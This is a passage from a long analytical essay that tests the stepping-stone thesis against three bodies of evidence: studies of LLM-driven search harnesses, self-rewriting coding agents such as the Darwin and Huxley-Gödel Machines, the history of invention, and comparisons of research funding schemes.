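The weak form of the thesis holds here, since the score led several searches into a trap. The search escaped by jumping straight from one good arrangement to a better one, without passing through a low-scoring stepping stone, like a search that can flip all four bits of the trap at once. The jump was possible because the model had learned about numerical optimisation from its training text, and the archive of old candidates contributed little.

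AdaEvolve has an archive, which it divides among separate populations called islands. When every island has stalled, it starts a new one from a randomly chosen old program. The experiment closest to an ablation of the archive fixed the number of islands. On a signal-filtering task, this lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.551 with two islands and to 0.609 with five. Restarting from an old program when every island has stalled therefore seems to help, although each average comes from only three runs.

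### Thirty harnesses against a greedy one

Researchers in this field usually do three runs because runs are expensive, but results vary a lot by chance. Gupta and colleagues set out to measure how much of the apparent progress in harness design is luck. They started from the greedy harness and added ingredients one at a time from two well-known systems, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover (2026), which gave them 30 harnesses to compare. TTT-Discover also trains its model during the search, but they used only its search component.

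They ran every harness with four models on three mathematical tasks, making 12 model-task pairs. The models had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible), and a more abstract problem about an inequality. Within each pair, every run got the same number of model outputs, from 1,600 for the two smallest models down to 160 for the largest. The whole study used more than 3.1 million outputs.

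Each harness had five runs per pair, and the greedy baseline had 30 or 100. The extra baseline runs let Gupta and his colleagues estimate how good the best of five greedy runs would usually be, and compare each harness's best result with that.

No harness did best on every pair of model and problem. Choosing the parent from several top scorers instead of just the best one produced no significant gain on any pair. Choosing some parents at random from the entire history raised scores for the smallest model on circle packing and for the two largest on the Heilbronn problem, but lowered them on other pairs. The fullest versions of OpenEvolve significantly outperformed greedy search on only one pair, and they often did worse than versions with some parts removed.

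To rank the harnesses overall, they estimated how often each would beat the greedy baseline on at least seven of the 12 pairs. The best harness built on the top candidate 80% of the time and on a random old one the other 20%. It beat the baseline in 91% of the simulated comparisons, compared with 3% for complete OpenEvolve. But with 30 harnesses, one was likely to look good by chance. Correcting for this raised the best harness's p-value from 0.023 to 0.678, which is far from significant.

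With only five runs per pair, failing to find a winner is weak evidence that none exists. Still, the leading harness protected stepping stones in a very simple way, by occasionally returning to any earlier candidate, however bad. If the effect is real, it supports a modest version of the thesis, in which a search follows the score most of the time and occasionally ignores it.

OpenEvolve includes a MAP-Elites grid, but its poor results provide little evidence about MAP-Elites as a method of quality-diversity search. The grid in these harnesses only supplied extra examples for the model to read. It did not determine which candidate to build on, and that was the choice that protected the stepping stones in the experiments with robots and bit strings.

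### Variety without better results

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) looked at variety more directly. They built 12 simple harnesses and ran them on five tasks: circle packing, finding a short route through 100 cities, cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers, scheduling computing jobs against a deadline, and writing a prompt that helps a model solve arithmetic problems.

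They found that candidates became more alike as a run went on, a pattern they call mode collapse. When they asked the model for many independent improvements on the starting candidate, without showing it any results, the candidates were more varied. The harness seems to cause the narrowing, since each new prompt contains the products of earlier ones. If the stepping-stone thesis is right, this narrowing should be harmful.

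Sakarvadia and her co-authors tried several ways to prevent it. One rule rejected a new candidate if it was too similar to one already in the population. Another asked a judge model whether a similar candidate was still meaningfully different, which is close to the check in *OMNI-EPIC*. A third rejected exact duplicates. The rules generally made the populations more varied but did not consistently improve the scores. On the route-finding task, the best routes found with the two rules that relied on similarity alone were about 3% longer than those from the unmodified harnesses. Three established systems, including OpenEvolve, also generated more variety on average than the simple harnesses and often scored lower.

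Their explanation is that collapse can be good or bad, depending on the idea the run collapses around. Pushing a run to explore something else might help if it settled early on a poor idea, but wastes time if it has found a good one. The harness can't easily detect which case applies.

They measured variety by using a separate model to turn each candidate's text into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. For code, this is a little like comparing maze robots by their wiring instead of by where they end up. Two programs can look quite different and still pack the circles in the same way, so requiring different-looking code may not produce different behaviour.

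In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem on several of their eight tasks by comparing routes by which cities they joined, and formulas by their outputs for the same inputs. They measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate, which is almost the same quantity that novelty search maximises with k set to 1. They ran 15 language models twice on each task in the same harness and recorded 72,000 calls to the models.

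Average novelty had almost no relationship to the final score. The best predictor was how often a run improved on its own best result, which explained about twice as much of the variation in scores as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. Successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space, while less successful ones kept jumping to distant regions without developing what they found. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the smallest models, kept producing highly novel solutions to a 60-city route problem, but they improved its results little.

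The link between frequent improvement and a high final score holds partly by definition, because a run's final score is the sum of its improvements. A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced a share of one model's output with that of a second model, which was about as good at solving the task outright but worse at refining an existing solution. On the route and packing tasks, results worsened steadily as the second model's share grew. The effect was weaker on a prompt-writing task. The researchers acknowledge that two models can also differ in ways other than their ability to refine solutions.

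Novelty did help, but only when the population as a whole stayed close together. Generations that contained novel candidates were then more likely to produce new best solutions. Novel candidates were useful when they were unusual variations on a good solution, but usually not when they were far from anything already explored.

This result counts less against novelty search than it seems to, because no harness in the study selected for novelty. Parents came only from the top-scoring fifth of the population, and the lowest scorers were deleted whenever the pool was full, so a novel candidate with a poor score could never have offspring. The study shows that novelty has little value in a search that discards low scorers. Testing the strong form of the thesis would require running the same models in a harness that chose parents for their novelty and used the score only to check whether the goal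 had been reached.

### How much do early scores reveal?

If good stepping stones usually score badly, a search's early scores should be poor predictors of its final score. Gupta and colleagues checked this by comparing each run's best score at several points with its final score. After a tenth of the run, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0 to 0.47 across the 12 pairs. By the halfway point, it was above 0.7 in 11 pairs and 0.65 in the other.

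Part of this correlation is built in, because a run's best score never falls, so a run that is far ahead at halfway can lose its lead only if others overtake it. A better test is whether the early scores help with decisions. Gupta and his colleagues tested this by using their recorded runs to simulate different ways to allocate a budget equal to five full runs. Some strategies started many runs with different harnesses and abandoned the weakest along the way.

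| How the budget was spent | Average score over 12 pairs | Score for Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs of the greedy harness | 84.35 | 56.05 |
| Five runs of one harness picked at random | 82.49 | 43.90 |
| One run each of five harnesses | 84.54 | 51.08 |
| 17 runs started, one kept after a quarter of its length | 84.87 | 45.48 |
| 12 runs started, cut to five, then two, then one | 85.75 | 52.42 |

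Abandoning runs with low early scores improved results on average. The gain over five greedy runs was small, at 1.4 points, but abandoning runs in stages did better than running five harnesses to the end on 11 of the 12 pairs.

In the last column, keeping only the leader after a quarter of the run gave a worse result than finishing five different runs with the model Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem. The early scores were not informative enough to make up for completing one run instead of five. With a slightly smaller model on the same problem, the same early cut raised the score from 29.1 to 35.8. So how informative an early score is depends on both the problem and the changes a particular model tends to make.

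Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that the median score of a run's first 15 candidates predicts its final score. Based on this finding, their method first uses part of the budget for independent attempts to improve the starting candidate, stopping when the best score levels off. It then gives the 15 highest-scoring candidates, excluding near-copies, to an ordinary harness as its first population. In all five tasks, averaged over the 12 simple harnesses, this beat using the whole budget for either the harness or independent attempts. The three established systems improved by 2% to 21% when they started from the single best early candidate.

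This initial round is a form of exploration, but it doesn't count in favour of the stepping-stone thesis, because the program keeps candidates from that round for their high scores. When Sakarvadia and her co-authors demanded much more variety in the starting population, its average score dropped and so did the final result. Trying many things at the start helped because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few.

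Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that strong early performance does not reliably predict the final outcome. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had the best first generation but did not make the largest gains afterwards. They compare different models after one generation out of 30, and Gupta's correlations were also weak that early, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. A model that starts in the lead also has less room to improve.

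### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In the experiments so far, the language model and harness stay the same while the candidates improve. A self-improving agent is a candidate that also makes the next candidate. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software.

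Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested changes to an agent's code instead of requiring proof that they would help. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent examines its own failures on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on the same kind of task. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

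The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. This works like the minimal criterion in some versions of novelty search, since an agent stays in the archive if it can produce offspring. The program is most likely to pick parents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this open-ended exploration, but it is quite goal-directed by the standards of novelty search, because benchmark scores influence the choice of parent and nothing measures how different an agent is from the others.

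To find out whether the archive mattered, they ran a version without it, in which the latest working agent always edited itself. This version did worse on both benchmarks. They explain that one bad edit made all later improvements harder, because the program had no earlier version to return to.

That result shows the value of keeping old agents, but not of keeping poor ones. The version without an archive built on the latest agent even when an earlier one had scored higher. A greedy version that always built on the best agent so far would also have recovered from bad edits. Testing the stepping-stone thesis requires a comparison with such a greedy version.

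The ancestry of the winning agent is more relevant because, at rounds 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent and yet led to the eventual winner. A strictly greedy search would have dropped both agents. They fit the description of stepping stones, but a small dip in score may only be bad luck. The program tested most agents on no more than 60 tasks, and with a 40% chance of success on each of 60 tasks, an agent's score would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The lineage also doesn't show that every path without a dip would have failed. A single run took about two weeks, which makes it hard to collect many such lineages.

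### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose coding because editing one's own code is a coding task. They assumed that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a loose link between the two.

Their measure is based on the clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's true value for the search is how good the best member of its clade will eventually be. Nobody can know this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the descendants that exist so far:

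clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose that two agents and their offspring have these results:

| Agent | Its own tests passed | Tests passed by its offspring | Own score | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 50% | 33% |
| B | 3 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 30% | 50% |

A search that selects agents by their own scores builds on A, while one that uses clade scores favours B, a mediocre agent with good offspring.

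Wang and colleagues compared their guide, the clade score, with those of two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which both rely on an agent's own benchmark performance. On the two benchmarks, the clade score had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with how well an agent's line eventually did, while the earlier guides had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. Some of this advantage is expected, because only the clade score uses results from descendants.

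The low correlations are the clearest support for the stepping-stone thesis in this literature. If the relationship is roughly linear, an agent's own score accounts for between 7% and 19% of the variation in how well its descendants do. But the correlations are positive, so agents with higher scores tended to have better descendants. The score was a weak guide, but on the whole these searches were not deceptive in the narrower sense of having a misleading score, although particular lineages may have been.

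On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine also found better agents than its two rivals, in less computing time. Its best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, while theirs solved 53.3% and 50%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as always using the best agent so far to make the next one, so SICA might have supplied the greedy comparison missing from the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation. But SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget and made no further changes, so its result doesn't settle the comparison.

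The clade score still measures progress toward the original goal, because it uses the same benchmark for descendants as for their ancestors and only waits until the descendants exist. The search component of TTT-Discover works in nearly the same way. It credits each candidate with the best score that any of its descendants has reached, and adds a bonus for candidates it has rarely built on. When Gupta and colleagues added ingredients from that system to the greedy harness, the largest gains came with this rule, especially on the Heilbronn problem, and later additions did not consistently help. The overall advantage was not statistically reliable, but researchers working on mathematics and on coding agents did arrive at very similar rules.

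The drawback is that the search has to build on a candidate before it can measure its worth. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is its own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem with Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each agent and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with only a few test results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw despite a poor start. But an agent that has failed many tests and has no descendants will rarely be picked, even if it would have been a good ancestor.

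An early score was more useful in circle packing than in the coding experiments, probably because an arrangement of circles only has to be good, while a self-improving agent has to solve the benchmark's tasks and also make useful changes to itself. The benchmark measures only how well it solves the tasks. This difference may grow as agents control more of the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not alter the archive or the rule for picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including one called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

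### How distant were these goals?

The thesis is about ambitious goals, and most of these tasks may not have been ambitious enough to test it. Circle packing, for example, has a dense score, so almost any valid attempt earns some credit and even a tiny improvement shows. In the run that *AdaEvolve* describes, the score rose from 0.96 to 2.44 in the first iteration, which was nearly nine-tenths of the run's total gain. The rest was mostly refinement, which novelty search has never been good at.

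Frontier-CS is a harder case for defenders of the thesis. GPT-5's median score from a single call was zero, so its first attempt scored nothing on more than half of the problems. This resembles the walking robot that falls over every time and learns nothing from its score. Yet AdaEvolve reached a median of 75 with 50 calls. Repeated attempts by a strong model were evidently enough to score above zero on most problems, and the score could then guide the search.

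The runs were also short. The largest model in Gupta's study had 40 rounds of four outputs each, the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 rounds, and the trajectory study had 30. By comparison, the lineage of Picbreeder's Skull was 74 generations long, and novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations to solve the hard maze. If a stepping stone leads to an improvement only after 50 further steps, an experiment that ends after 40 will miss its benefit. Longer runs could change the conclusion about archives, but they would be expensive. Gupta's smallest models had 100 rounds, though, and greedy search was hard to beat even there.

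The studies cover a narrower range of tasks than you might expect from their number. Three include circle packing, and two include finding a short route through a set of cities. Nearly all the tasks involve packing, routing, scheduling, fitting a formula or improving a short piece of text or code. The studies agree that adding variety does not reliably improve results, which is good evidence about tasks of this kind, for which people have been developing methods for decades.

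That history matters because language models have learned from it. When AdaEvolve's run got stuck at 2.541, it got past that score by using a numerical method that any optimisation textbook covers. The method may have been invented through work that seemed irrelevant to packing circles, but the search did not have to repeat that work. Stanley and Lehman would probably say that the goal was only one stepping stone away, and for a model with that training they may be right. Such a model can skip stepping stones that people have already found and written about, but these experiments don't show how well it would do where nobody has found them yet.

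## Does the history of invention support the argument?

Stanley and Lehman draw much of their case from the history of invention. Their examples show that the ancestors of an invention often look nothing like it, which supports the weak form of the thesis. They give less support to the strong form, because most of the people who found those ancestors were pursuing goals of their own.

### Vacuum tubes and magnetrons

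In the 1880s, Thomas Edison was investigating why his light bulbs blackened when he noticed that a current could cross the empty space inside one. He made little use of this. In 1904, John Ambrose Fleming, an adviser to Marconi's radio company, used the effect to detect radio signals. Lee de Forest soon added a third electrode, hoping for a better detector, and telephone engineers developed his tube into an amplifier for long-distance calls. By the time engineers started to build electronic computers, around 1940, factories had been making tubes for radio sets for years.

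As Stanley and Lehman point out, nobody in this chain wanted a computer. But Fleming and the telephone engineers each had a goal, and they could tell whether a new tube was better than the last. Their goals were modest in Stanley and Lehman's sense, since each was about one step from what people already had.

Computing also depended on vacuum tubes less than the example implies. In 1941, Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer in Berlin that used telephone relays instead. Tubes made later machines far faster, but people working directly on automatic calculation had already made progress without them.

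The magnetron, a tube that produces microwaves, has a similar history. Albert Hull developed early versions at General Electric around 1920 while looking for a way to control a tube's current with a magnet. In 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot built a much more powerful one at the University of Birmingham because Britain needed radar that worked at short wavelengths. Percy Spencer was working on radar magnetrons at Raytheon when, as the story goes, one melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. He then tried heating other food with a magnetron, and Raytheon went on to develop a microwave oven.

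A company that wanted a faster oven in 1920 would have had no reason to pay for Hull's experiments. Yet radar engineers could measure their progress clearly, by power at a given wavelength, and pursuing that measure led them to the device that made the oven possible. The melted chocolate was an accident, but all the work before and after it was a deliberate attempt to solve a stated problem.

### Four kinds of lucky discovery

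Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorts such stories into four types. He started from the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected accounts of happy accidents in science for decades. Yaqub asked whether each discoverer had been trying to solve a particular problem, and whether the discovery solved that problem or another one. He named the types after people who had written about them.

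| Type | Was the researcher after something in particular? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Richet was measuring the threshold doses of poisons and found that a substance could sensitise the body, which helped explain allergies |
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
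| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began to use the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

On one of its two readings, the strong form says that giving up a goal makes a person more likely to reach it. Mertonian cases count against that reading. Goodyear never gave up, and he probably recognised what the stove had done because he had been trying for ten years. But his story supports the weak form, because the successful step didn't look like progress until he had taken it.

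If the strong form means that people without a goal are more likely to find something great of some kind, the Bushian and Stephanian cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Wells's discovery also comes close to the first reading if we consider society rather than one person, since surgeons had long wanted to relieve pain and the answer came from someone watching a show. But no type in the table describes a person who reaches a goal by abandoning it.

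Walpolian cases, in which the discoverer finds one thing while looking for another, are the easiest to mistake for searches without an objective. Spencer's oven is one if we count his work on radar as the search. Such cases suggest that pursuing one goal can produce stepping stones to another, and they support having many different goals at least as much as having none.

Yaqub gives a longer chain of this kind. In the 1850s, William Perkin was trying to make artificial quinine, a malaria drug, and made a dye from coal tar instead. Paul Ehrlich later found that dyes could stain bacteria selectively, and wondered whether a chemical could also kill them selectively. In the 1920s, Gerhard Domagk and others began testing dyes against infections, and found that one chemical group in them, the sulfonamide, killed bacteria. A textile dye is an unlikely step toward an antibacterial drug, but Perkin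 was looking for a medicine when he made his, and Domagk's employers had hired him to find a treatment for disease.

The type of serendipity can change with the period a historian chooses. Roy Plunkett was looking for a safe refrigerant when he made Teflon, which at first was too expensive to be useful. Yaqub classes the discovery as Stephanian at that point, but as Walpolian once the developers of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas. We also can't use his collection of 118 stories to estimate how common each type is, because he required only that each story be plausible, and Merton suspected that many such anecdotes were exaggerated. Yaqub concludes that serendipity doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for untargeted research or weaken the case for targeted research.

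### How far away were the bomb and the Moon?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both began with an enormous goal and reached it within a decade. Stanley and Lehman can reply that their argument makes an exception for goals one stepping stone away, but that reply needs to be checked against what people already knew and could build when each project began.

The answer is fairly good for the bomb. By 1942, when the project began in earnest, physicists had discovered the neutron, nuclear fission and plutonium, and they had strong reasons to expect that a chain reaction would work. Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and spent years looking unsuccessfully for an element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission in 1938 while trying to identify what uranium turned into when they bombarded it with neutrons. According to an account that Yaqub quotes, they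 had asked whether one of the products was radium.

The discovery of fission is one of the best historical cases for the thesis, because Szilard pursued the distant goal and failed, while Hahn and Strassmann found the missing step by asking a different question. But Szilard's goal was still useful. He understood at once what fission meant because he had been looking for it, and he helped persuade the American government to act. Hahn and Strassmann's question was also precise, and they designed their experiments to answer it.

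Apollo had even more to build on. When President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, rockets had already carried a person into orbit, and missile programmes had developed inertial guidance, which tracks a vehicle's position by measuring its own acceleration. NASA still had to build a much larger rocket, a landing craft and a way for two spacecraft to meet near the Moon. These problems were formidable, but engineers could state them in 1961 and measure their progress on each.

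No agreed list of the necessary steps exists for either project, so we can't say what share of them existed at the start. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a Pentagon study of where the technology in 20 weapon systems had come from, provides a rough equivalent for missiles, though it covers only technology that a system's predecessor had lacked. About 41% of the new contributions to the Lance missile and 60% of those to Minuteman II came after development of the missile had begun.

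So a directed project can produce many of its own stepping stones rather than only assembling other people's, at least when the underlying science is in place. It can also leave some for others, even if it fails to reach its own goal. The American military never put its Navaho missile into service, but the Hindsight teams repeatedly traced inertial navigation, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines back to engineers' efforts to build it.

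### Three attempts to count

Single cases can support almost any view of invention, and in the 1960s and 1970s several groups tried to settle the matter by counting.

For *Project HINDSIGHT*, teams of military scientists and engineers analyzed each weapon system to identify technology that its predecessor lacked. They traced each item back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. Of the 710 events they documented, 61% were aimed at a specific system requirement. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

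*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968) seemed to find the opposite. It traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping molecules to study them). It divided the events behind them into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development. Non-mission research made up about 70% of the events and peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019).

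The two studies disagree partly because they covered different periods. Hindsight counted nothing before 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened twenty years before an innovation, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones had. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission and 30 were mission-oriented, a study of only the last 20 years would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 mission-oriented ones, so the non-mission share would drop from 70% to 53%. This estimate leaves out the separate timing of development work, which probably came late and would lower the share further.

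The shorter period therefore explains some of the gap, but far from all of it. The choice of inventions also matters. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Hindsight studied improvements to established military equipment, while some of the TRACES innovations were wholly new and likely to be closer to basic science. Hindsight's method also excluded anything a weapon shared with its predecessor, including most of physics. Both studies counted events, so a large discovery could count for no more than a small one. The transistor was one of only a handful of events from basic science in Hindsight, also according to the magazine.

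Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a third count in 1976, *The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science*. They took ten leading advances in heart and lung medicine and identified the research articles that were essential to them. They classed 62% of these articles as basic research, and found that 41% reported work that was not clinically oriented at the time. People who want more money for basic research have often cited these figures.

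Basic research can have a practical aim. Although 62% of the key articles were basic, only 41% had no clinical orientation, so at least 21% were basic research with a clinical purpose. In total, 59% of the key articles had some clinical orientation.

The count has remained controversial. Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, returned to it in the British Medical Journal, and Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) defends it against a critic in a panel discussion. Its obvious weakness is that it depends on judgements about which articles were essential and which were basic. Counting the papers cited in clinical guidelines would give a very different result, since guidelines seldom cite basic research. Hindsight at least tested for this kind of problem by having two teams study the same torpedo. One team investigated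 nearly 40% more events than the other, but the larger set contained about 90% of the smaller one, and the teams got similar results for who had paid for the work and who had done it.

All three counts also classify research by whether it served a practical mission, or by whether it was basic, while the strong form needs a count of research done without any objective. A chemist working out the structure of a crystal has an objective even if no agency has given her a mission. A high share of non-mission research shows that many stepping stones to an invention come from people who are not pursuing that invention, but it doesn't show that those people had no objective.

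### The work that led nowhere

Studying only successful inventions shows how many of their precursors were unrelated to the eventual goal, but not how likely an unrelated project was to become a precursor. For example, a historian who traces the microwave oven backwards will find the magnetron but miss the thousands of other devices from the same years that had nothing to do with ovens and never contributed to one. The six Picbreeder pictures raised a similar problem because Woolley and Stanley chose them from those that users had already found.

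Most of an invention's important ancestors can come from projects with other aims even when aiming at the invention works better. Suppose that an invention had ten important ancestors, seven from projects with other aims and three from projects aimed at the invention. If there were 1,000 aimed projects and 10,000 others, 0.3% of the aimed projects produced an ancestor, compared with 0.07% of the others, so an aimed project was more than four times as likely to contribute. If there were only 1,000 others, the same ten ancestors would mean that 0.7% of the others contributed, more than twice the rate for aimed projects.

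Hindsight is the only one of the three with even a rough figure for total effort. In the period it covered, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If each dollar had been equally useful to weapons, about 60% of the knowledge used in them would have come from defence money. The actual share was 95%, which makes a defence dollar about 11 times as productive as a dollar from industry or another agency. Some of that 95% was indirect support through defence companies. If we count only the knowledge the department paid for directly, just over 85%, the ratio drops to about 3.4.

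This counts against the first reading of the strong form, since money aimed at weapons contributed more to weapons. But the period was too short to capture slow discoveries, and the teams worked for the department whose spending they examined. They also relied partly on what companies told them. The team that studied Minuteman II reported that industry was usually happy to supply evidence of its contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the time and the records. The calculation also leaves out whatever the other $6 billion achieved outside weapons, which is what matters for the second reading.

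*Project HINDSIGHT* describes at least four cases in which a respected researcher whose approach had lost out to a more popular one left, found new funding, and went on to produce what became a dominant technology. The report argues that a strict test of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped all four. These cases are good evidence that expert ratings can reject valuable stepping stones. But the report acknowledges that the study had no control group and did not investigate failures. Its teams had no reason to look for researchers who left in the same way and turned out to be wrong, so nobody can say whether the experts' ratings were poor overall.

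A fair comparison would choose research projects before anyone knew which would succeed, then follow them forward. It would need people aiming at a given invention, people aiming at something else, and people with no particular aim. Histories of invention tend to merge the last two groups, although the strong form of the argument is mainly about people with no particular aim. The comparison would also have to record each project's cost, and count separately how often projects reached the given invention and how often they produced something else of value. Given the delays reported in TRACES, it would have to run for at least 30 years. Comparisons of funding schemes also follow researchers forward, but over shorter periods.

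Even then, somebody would have to decide what counts as a failure. Navaho would count as one if the study ended with the project's cancellation by the military, but as a great success if the study included the missiles that used its technology. Sorting projects by aim is no easier. Yaqub warns that a grant proposal records what the researcher thought would win the money, which may differ from what she planned to do or expected to find.

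## Does funding open-ended research produce more breakthroughs than funding set goals?

Unlike histories of invention, studies of research funding can follow scientists forward in time and compare those funded on different terms. The best-known comparison is between scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, and those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more breakthroughs, but their funding differed from NIH grants in several ways, only some of which have much to do with working without a goal.

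### People or projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists and lets them decide what to study. An NIH grant usually pays for a project the scientist has described in advance. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the Institute also tolerates early failures, while the NIH reviews its grantees after short periods and is unforgiving of failure when they apply for renewal.

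A simple comparison would be unfair because the Institute picks people who are already doing well. The three economists therefore compared its investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists. They used propensity-score weighting, which meant estimating each scientist's chance of an appointment from their earlier record and giving more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the appointees. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how much each group changed. For example, if appointees went from two major papers each to five, while the comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers per appointee.

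After these corrections, the Howard Hughes investigators published high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new topics. They also had more flops, or papers with few citations by their authors' own standards. The flops are evidence that the Institute did more than spot rising stars, whose weakest papers would be expected to improve too. However, scientists who publish more papers tend to have both more hits and more flops.

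The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The Institute's selectors look for people who are about to do outstanding work, and if they are good at this, the people they chose would have outperformed the others even without the appointment. An appointment also brings generous funding, and its prestige may attract citations and talented students.

Even if the whole effect came from the funding, we couldn't tell which feature of it mattered. The investigators had more freedom to choose topics, more time before anyone judged their results, and more protection if early work failed. The stepping-stone thesis is that aiming at a distant goal excludes the work that would reach it, so it mainly concerns freedom of topic. Time and tolerance of failure matter to the thesis too, because a stepping stone may look like a failure for years, but they can help just as much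 when the scientist has a fixed goal. The selection of people isn't part of the thesis, and selecting them by their past success is a way of following a score.

### Why pay for failure?

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gives a mathematical account of why patience might help. A worker has two periods, and in each she can use a conventional method or a new one. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability p₁. Nobody knows the new method's probability, p₂. At first it looks worse than the conventional method, but a single success would make it look better:

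E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂|S]

Here E[p₂] is the new method's expected chance of success before she tries it, and E[p₂|S] is its expected chance after one success. If she explores, she tries the new method first, keeps it if it works, and goes back to the conventional one if it fails. This does at least as well as using the conventional method twice if

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂|S] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂|S] − p₁)

The term after the minus sign is how much first-period success she should be willing to give up for information about the new method.

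Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and the new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. Using the conventional method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new method first, then switching to the conventional one if it fails, gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 successes, so the new method is worth trying even though it is less likely to succeed on the first attempt.

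More time gives the researcher more reason to explore, because she can use a good method for longer once she finds it. In this example, the new method needs at least a one-in-three chance of working to be worth trying over two periods, but only a one-in-eleven chance over ten. A longer grant can therefore justify a riskier choice even if the goal stays the same.

Manso then adds an employer who can see whether the worker succeeds but not which method she uses. The employer wants the cheapest contract that will get the worker to explore. That contract pays nothing extra for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success after a failure so that she keeps working if the new method fails. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

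The contract may even pay for early failure. In the example above, two successes are 1.6 times as likely if she explores (40% against 25%), while an early failure is only 1.2 times as likely (60% against 50%), so two successes are the better sign that she explored. If the conventional method worked 60% of the time and the new one had a 45% chance of always working, an early failure would be the better sign, because exploring would make it 1.38 times as likely and two successes only 1.25 times as likely. Manso calls this second kind of exploration radical, and shows that paying for failure can then be the cheapest way to encourage it.

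The worker has to believe the employer will keep the promise. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can't reproduce the best contract for exploration, and in some cases can't get the worker to explore at all. This is a reason to doubt that short, renewable grants will encourage risky research. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), he gives academic tenure as an example of an arrangement that encourages exploration by protecting people when they fail.

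All of this concerns how to motivate the scientist, and it only partly supports the stepping-stone thesis. The definition of success never changes, and the worker drops the new method after one failure. The contract protects her from the consequences of a failed idea, but she doesn't build on that idea. In the four-bit trap, a patient employer would still pay her after she tried 0111 and scored zero, but she would then go straight back to 0000.

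### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory with volunteers who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, they chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, sugar content and lemon content, with more than six million possible combinations. They had a letter from a previous manager, who recommended selling a sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district. The most profitable strategy was to sell a sweet, cheap pink one outside a school.

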